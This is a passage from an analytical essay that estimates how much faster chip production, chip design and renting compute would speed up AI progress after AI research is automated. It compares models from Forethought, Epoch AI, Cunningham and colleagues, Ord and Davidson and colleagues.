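The scenario depends on a large rise in the leader's revenue or very generous investors. Dylan Patel expects the world to add 90–100 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2029. If the leader rented 40% of 100 gigawatts at $25 million per megawatt, the new capacity alone would cost it $1 trillion a year. A developer that uses a quarter of its compute for customers would have to earn $100 million per megawatt on that quarter to cover its rent, about three times what the leading labs earned in 2026.

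### Which assumptions matter most

Changing the leader's share of new chips has a slightly larger effect than changing the gains in chip production and design.

| Change to the scenario | Gain after 2 years | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Leader gets only 20% of new chips every year | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Leader gets 20%, then 40%, then 60% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| No gains in chip production or design | 0.9 | 1.3 |
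| Gains in chip production and design twice as large | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The leader might get only 20% of new chips if a second company automated its research at about the same time and bid equally high. That would reduce the leader's gain by 0.9 years but leave the world's total unchanged. If chip production and design stayed on trend, the world would gain nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the trend used for comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic were already increasing their shares of the world's compute in 2026. If the leader would have reached 25% by the end of the third year without full automation, only 1.0 of the 2.0 years counts as acceleration. If compute were normally tripling every year, the same 2.9-fold gain would equal slightly less than one year of normal growth.

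### Extra chips during a burst of research

Measuring extra compute in years of growth can understate the value of chips that arrive early. Doubling a developer's compute lets it run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments, so a shortage of experiments doesn't get worse. Research could then go nearly twice as fast, with some of the gain lost to duplicated work.

In the scenario, the leader has about a third more compute than the trend would give it, from soon after the start until the end of the first year. If software would otherwise make five years of progress in that year, a third more research could add up to 1.7 years. If duplicated work halved the effect, the gain would still be about 0.8 years. Under the earlier rule, which counts hardware as half of AI progress, the same chips would add less than 0.3 years.

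A leading AI developer has a strong reason to rent chips quickly, even at a high price, because the same number of chips would add far less two years later if the burst of fast progress had ended by then. Doubling compute in the third year would still double the pace of progress, but that pace would be slower to begin with.

### Models that leave out faster chip-making

The best-known forecasts of what happens after AI research is automated mostly concern software. Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion holds compute constant, which makes it easier to see whether software progress could accelerate on its own. As a result, the model can't be used to estimate how much a leading developer would gain from buying chips in the meantime.

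Chan and colleagues also concentrate on software, because hardware takes much longer to improve. They conclude that software alone might cause an intelligence explosion, which they define as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They add that AI-driven hardware improvements would make one more likely.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, includes growth in a developer's compute but leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up hardware research, hardware production or the wider economy. It follows progress from an automated coder, an AI that can replace a developer's entire coding staff, to AI that can do all the research. The last stage is superintelligence, defined as AI far ahead of the best humans at almost every mental task.

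Its simulation results vary widely, depending largely on how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In some simulations, going from full automation to superintelligence takes months, while in others software progress slows and the developer needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, adjusted its results by hand.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model's result | Lifland's own estimate |
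|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He gave two main reasons for raising the chances. One was that the model left out hardware and economic automation, which he thought might make a substantial difference even within a year. The other was that developers with vast amounts of AI labour could choose research that needs less compute. He also thought that unknown flaws in the model probably made its projected progress too fast, but that the other considerations outweighed this.

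His adjustment adds four percentage points for the first year and another 13 for the next two. This fits the delays in chip-making, but part of the increase comes from his second reason. His three years also start earlier than ours, because they begin with an automated coder, which comes before full automation of AI R&D. If full automation came a year later, chip-makers would have only two of his three years to contribute.

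### Investment in an economic model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a whole economy that can invest its output in chips, fabs and data centres, or in research into hardware and software. More compute and better algorithms let AI automate more work, which raises output and leaves more to invest. With its median settings, *GATE* puts artificial general intelligence in 2034.

The model includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive than gradual expansion. It can also include limits such as scarce energy. These features account for some of the delay between having money and having chips, which a model that converts dollars directly into compute would leave out.

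But *GATE* assumes a single planner who chooses investment to benefit consumers as much as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows the future. Such a planner would expand ASML and its suppliers well before the shortage, whereas real companies waited because they feared another slump. *GATE* has an optional setting for uncertainty, which should make investment more cautious.

A single planner also has no rivals to buy out, so the model cannot represent one developer gaining compute that another loses. This makes it more useful for estimating the world's total compute than the leader's advantage. In our scenario, the world gained about half a year of trend growth, while the leader gained two years.

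### When revenue can sustain acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or other outside help. Their model can describe the whole economy or one company. Progress accelerates if three effects add up to more than 1:

software loop + training loop + research-compute loop > 1

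In the software loop, better AI improves algorithms, which then improve AI. In the training loop, better AI earns money for more training compute and data. In the research-compute loop, the money pays for more experiments and more automated researchers. The training loop could be strong enough to sustain acceleration even if algorithms didn't improve.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the software loop, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the software loop would reach 1 if each extra point on the index made AI research 15% more productive.

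Recent gains seem to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they also think the gain per point has been growing.

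At 9% per point, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the two economic loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Nobody has measured how strong those two loops are. The formula also assumes that doubling revenue doubles the amount of compute a developer adds each year. This is roughly right for one company if chip prices barely change, but not if its orders are large enough to raise them.

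We can adjust for this using the earlier examples of chip supply. When all buyers doubled their spending at an elasticity of 0.2, they got only 12% more new chips. That would make the compute part of the economic loops about a sixth as strong as the formula assumes. A single company that made up a third of the market got 57% more by doubling its spending, so for that company the compute part would be about two-thirds as strong as the formula assumes. Revenue could therefore help one developer accelerate even if it did little for the field as a whole.

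Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research to future work. Including it could increase the combined effect, because some of the revenue would then pay for better chips as well as more of them.

### How long each loop takes

In Ord's analysis, some feedback loops take far longer to complete than others. An AI system might improve the software tools around it in seconds. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower parts of AI development stay the same.

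Ord discusses an idea that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose researchers are computer programs, and they take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, the times add up to four years, by which point computers would in theory be infinitely fast.

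The time it takes to make chips would break this pattern well before then. If no doubling could take less than a year, computers would be eight times as fast after four years and would keep doubling every year, which is still very rapid growth. Ord thinks a minimum loop time like this could well turn accelerating growth into steady exponential growth, which would later level off as AI approached some other limit.

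Ord's distinction between a loop's strength and its speed helps explain how Forethought can think hardware progress is likely to keep accelerating even though it would do little in the first two years. Ord does not model investment or estimate how much better chips could become.

### The odds when the loops combine

Davidson and colleagues estimate how likely AI progress is to accelerate with different loops in operation, again leaving aside human obstacles.

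| Loops in operation | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | About 50% |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% |

If software alone doesn't make AI progress accelerate, these figures imply a 50% chance that adding better chip technology will. If that isn't enough either, they imply a 60% chance that adding chip production will. The figures are rough and concern whether progress eventually accelerates, so the 90% is not a forecast for the first three years.

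The same paper describes three ways this could happen. In the gradual scenario, acceleration needs all three loops, so progress starts at roughly the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows, and after a lull hardware becomes the main driver of progress. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip-making so much that hardware becomes the main driver before software progress visibly slows.

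### Fast software or slow hardware

The main disagreement is about how far software progress can go before the first new chips arrive. If automated research is as fast as Greenblatt expects, far more capable AI might already exist by the time a chip designed in the first year reaches volume production, near the end of the second year. Renting chips and tuning existing fabs could still affect this burst of software progress, but new chip designs and new fabs would come too late.

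Very capable AI might also shorten the delays. It could make better use of existing factories or find a quicker way to build machines. But it could not make wafers already in the fab finish months earlier, and it would need time to build anything new. In this case, hardware would mainly affect what happened after the burst, such as how many copies of the new AI the world could run.

Software progress might instead stall early for lack of compute. Dwarkesh Patel asked Greenblatt why researchers had made some breakthroughs only once they had enormous amounts of compute, when less would have been enough. For example, Greenblatt thinks developers could probably have trained GPT-3 to reason at length and got interesting results in mathematics. He replied that large amounts of compute make up for bugs and badly chosen settings, but that far more expert labour would also have helped. If automated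 researchers make fewer mistakes, they will need less compute than people did.

Some improvements may work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for the main stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. To show what this could mean, they give an extreme model in which T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms:

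capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose T is 100 and A is 50. Doubling A to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Doubling A again to 200 does nothing, because T is now the smaller number. If T then doubles to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000. In such a world, automated researchers would soon have better algorithms than their chips could use, and each new batch of chips would raise capability a lot by letting them use more of that algorithmic progress.

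Another explanation for the evidence is that developers were training ever larger models, so they looked for methods that worked well at large scale. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that suit small models. Past data cannot show how many such methods exist, because few people had reason to look for them.

If software progress does stall, the pace will depend on hardware and could be slow. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests the feedback loops outside algorithms may take five to 20 years, rather than a few months. In our scenario, the leader's compute grows 2.3-fold in the second year and 2.7-fold in the third, while the world's grows 1.9-fold and then 2.1-fold. All four rates are above the assumed trend of 1.7-fold but below the threefold growth in the world's compute in 2025.
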